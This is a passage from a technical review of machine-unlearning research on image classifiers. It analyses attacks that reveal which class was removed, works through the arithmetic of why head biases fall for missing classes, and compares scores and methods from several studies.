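The second group needs no images. For each label, the outsider starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to make the model as confident as possible in that label. The results look like noise to a person, but the model assigns most of them to the intended class with high confidence. For a forgotten class, the highest probability the model gives to any label is much lower. The outsider flags a label if this probability falls below a cutoff, or sorts the labels into two sets and flags the set whose predictions have higher entropy.

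With access to the weights, the outsider can calculate which pixel changes will help. If the outsider can see only the model's answers, they can search with a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters the most successful images.

The table gives average success rates over the four datasets. The first two columns of figures also average over the five unlearning methods.

| Attack | Access required | One class removed, % | Three classes removed, % | Retrained models only, one class, % |
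|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of head weights, k-means clustering | Weights and images | 85.22 | 87.28 | 90.25 |
| Difference of head weights, decision tree | Weights and images | 91.56 | 96.12 | 93.75 |
| Synthesised inputs, confidence cutoff | Weights | 98.45 | 91.22 | 99.75 |
| Synthesised inputs, confidence cutoff | Answers only | 77.75 | 75.89 | 78.50 |

These figures look better than they are because the baseline is too low. Zheng and colleagues define success as the share of classes that the attack correctly classifies as forgotten or retained, and compare it with a guessing rate of 50%. Someone who labels every class as retained would score 90% if one of ten classes had been forgotten, and 70% if three had.

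By this standard, the answers-only attack does worse than no attack when one class is missing. It could still be useful, because an attack that flags the right class and two others narrows ten candidates to three, even though it scores only 80%. The published averages do not show how often this happened. For the weight comparisons, 50% may be the right baseline if the researchers tested equal numbers of retained and forgotten heads, as they did in one of their plots.

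The attack that synthesises inputs using the weights clearly gives information about which class was removed. It also works on retrained models, so its success does not mean that the network retains any information about the class.

On retrained SVHN models, this attack's success fell sharply once more than four classes were missing. The cutoff may be partly responsible. It is the average confidence over all labels minus $\alpha$ standard deviations, and missing classes lower the average. Suppose a share $f$ of the labels are missing and all have the same low confidence, while the rest have the same high confidence. The rule then flags the missing labels only if

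$$\alpha < \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

With ten labels, this limit is 3 when one is missing, about 1.2 when four are missing, and 1 when five are missing. An outsider with a better rule might therefore still find the missing classes.

### Why the missing class has a low bias

An outsider with the weights may not need to synthesise anything, because the biases in the classification head can give the class away. For an image with true class $y$, the usual training loss is $L = -\ln p_y$. Written in terms of the logits, this is

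$$L = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is the softmax probability $p_k$, and the first term contributes $-1$ if $k$ is the true class. Since the bias $b_k$ is simply added to $z_k$, its gradient is the same:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k = y \\ p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Gradient descent moves each bias opposite to its gradient. An image of a truck therefore raises the truck bias and lowers all the others. If no image has the label "automobile", the automobile bias only goes down.

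For example, suppose a model initially gives each of ten labels a probability of 0.1 and trains on equal numbers of images from the nine retained classes. With learning rate $\eta$, the first step raises each retained bias by about $0.011\eta$ on average and lowers the automobile bias by $0.1\eta$. The gradient on the automobile bias is proportional to $p_k$, so it shrinks as the model learns not to predict automobile. Momentum, weight decay and other training settings also affect the final bias.

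This explains the low biases that Zheng and colleagues found for the removed classes in their study of classification-head bias, which removed classes 3, 4 and 5 of CIFAR-10 (cat, deer and dog in the usual numbering). The published scores imply that the average bias of these classes was about 0.19 below that of the retained classes after retraining, and 0.10 below after fine-tuning on the retained images. In the original model, the two averages differed by less than 0.01.

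Hatami and colleagues found a similar pattern in a five-layer network after removing the cat class. Several unlearning methods pushed the bias for cats well below zero, while their own method, DAMP, left it unchanged. They caution that a large negative bias does not prove that unlearning succeeded or necessarily harm the network.

### Three scores for the bias signal

Zheng and colleagues proposed three scores for how much the forgotten classes' biases stand out. Let $b_f$ and $b_r$ be the sets of forgotten-class and retained-class biases, $\bar{b}_f$ and $\bar{b}_r$ their averages, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The bias stability coefficient (BSC), median bias gap (MBG) and minimal bias score (MBS), all given as percentages, are

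$$\mathrm{BSC} = \frac{1}{1 + |\bar{b}_f - \bar{b}_r|}$$

$$\mathrm{MBG} = \sigma\big(\mathrm{median}(b_f) - \min(b_r)\big), \qquad \mathrm{MBS} = \sigma\big(\min(b_f) - \min(b_r)\big)$$

BSC is 100% when the averages are equal. MBS falls below 50% when a forgotten class has the lowest bias in the head, and MBG falls below 50% when the median bias of the forgotten classes is lower than the bias of every retained class. With one forgotten class, MBG and MBS are identical.

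The table shows results for removing one class. The researchers designed TS-BGRM and LB-HR to keep the biases inconspicuous. LB-HR adds a penalty whenever a forgotten class's bias falls below a set limit.

| Model | Forget accuracy, CIFAR-10, % | BSC, CIFAR-10, % | MBG and MBS, CIFAR-10, % | MBG and MBS, Tiny-ImageNet, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.20 | 97.09 | 51.08 | 50.63 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 86.29 | 46.51 | 50.07 |
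| Fine-tuning | 0.00 | 93.29 | 48.52 | 50.28 |
| Random labels | 0.00 | 95.41 | 49.07 | 50.58 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 94.48 | 48.90 | 50.58 |
| NegGrad+ | 8.10 | 87.45 | 46.81 | 49.65 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 61.08 | 35.03 | 45.81 |
| UNSIR | 2.90 | 96.76 | 51.16 | 52.27 |
| SSD | 38.76 | 99.50 | 50.46 | 50.51 |
| BiasShift | 0.00 | 6.26 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| TS-BGRM | 0.00 | 97.22 | 51.05 | 50.91 |
| LB-HR | 0.00 | 97.01 | 49.68 | 50.43 |

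On CIFAR-10, an outsider who knew that one class was missing and guessed the class with the lowest bias would have been right for the retrained model and most of the unlearned ones, including LB-HR, where the forgotten class's bias was only about 0.013 below the next lowest. On Tiny-ImageNet, the guess would have been right only for NegGrad+, SCRUB and BiasShift. With 200 classes, each label starts with a probability of about 0.005, so training initially lowers a missing class's bias much more slowly.

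Zheng and colleagues generally treat higher scores as better, but whether they are depends on what the operator wants to hide. A high score means the missing class is harder to find. If the operator wants the model to pass for one that never saw the class, its score should match the retrained model's. TS-BGRM's BSC is about 11 points above the retrained model's and almost the same as the original model's. A high score can also mean that the model has changed little. SSD has the highest BSC in the table, yet it still recognised 38.76% of the forgotten-class images.

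The scores also leave out the weight vectors in the head. The gradient for $w_k$ is the bias gradient multiplied by the features $\phi(x)$. Its entries can have either sign in general, but the features that enter ResNet-18's head are never negative, so when a class is absent, the loss pushes its weights down, as it does the bias, or leaves them unchanged. A model with ordinary biases might still reveal the removed class through these weights. The bias study did not test TS-BGRM or LB-HR with the synthesised-input attack, which might detect this.

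### Exposure without residual information, and the reverse

A retrained model has no residual information about the forgotten class, but its biases can still reveal which class is missing. The synthesised-input attack identifies the class almost every time. An unlearning method therefore cannot avoid this exposure by imitating retraining more closely.

TS-BGRM illustrates the opposite case. It freezes all the feature layers and trains only the head, in two stages. The first stage uses forgotten-class images but reverses the gradient for the forgotten class's bias, so that this bias falls along with the retained ones. The second uses retained images to restore their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model has zero forget accuracy and unremarkable biases, but its features retain all the information they had before. A layer-wise comparison with the original model would reveal this, but an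 outsider who has only the unlearned model cannot make that comparison.

The audit by Dehghani and colleagues works only if the removed class is known. An outsider with the weights might identify that class from the biases or from synthesised inputs, then use the audit to recover it.

An operator could delete the forgotten class's output, leaving an outsider no bias to read and no label to synthesise inputs for. This would make the class harder to identify but would not remove information about it from the features. Dehghani and colleagues report that their audit still works without the output weights for the forgotten class, as long as the outsider knows which class to look for.

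### Whether anyone has tested the original claims

There appears to be no published test of whether a large weight distance or a single-class collapse predicts how easily an outsider can identify the removed class. Such a test would apply many unlearning methods to the same classifier, measure both quantities for each resulting model, and compare them with the success of attacks like these. The evidence is indirect, and most of it counts against the claims.

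BiasShift and UNSIR are both awkward cases for weight distance. BiasShift changes only one bias, yet anyone who reads the head can see which class is missing. UNSIR moved ResNet-18 far enough to indicate a possible Streisand effect under the two-sided distance rule, but its biases were among the least conspicuous in the bias study. This comparison is rough because each team trained its own models.

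Hu and colleagues tested an attack in which an outsider with the weights of both versions of the model subtracts one set from the other, treats the difference as an estimate of the removed image's gradient, and searches for an image whose gradient points in the same direction. The attack often produced a recognisable picture of the removed image after a single-step unlearning method, but usually did not after retraining. Retraining can change the weights more, but the randomness of training obscures the direction of the change.

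They also tried fine-tuning the unlearned model on 100 extra images as a defence. Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01, which would normally move the weights further, increased the visual difference between the recovered and true images from 0.43 to 0.57 on a standard scale, but also reduced accuracy. Larger weight changes probably leaked less information in these experiments, although the attack recovers individual images and is not meant to identify a missing class.

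The class membership inference test by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues comes closest to testing the claim about single-class collapse. In their setting, the outsider already knows which class was removed and has to decide whether a model is unlearned or retrained. A retrained model usually labels automobiles as trucks, so a model that labels them all as frogs, or spreads its predictions evenly, would be more suspicious than one that labels them all as trucks.

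The label-leakage study gives no evidence that scattered predictions hide which class was removed. Random-label unlearning pushes predictions towards an even spread, but the synthesised-input attack with access to the weights scored 100% against it and 92.50% against gradient ascent. However, Zheng and colleagues did not report how either method's predictions were distributed. Gradient ascent also removed less of the class, with forget accuracies of 16.89% on CIFAR-10 and 28.62% on SVHN, and a class that the model still partly recognises is probably harder to identify as missing.
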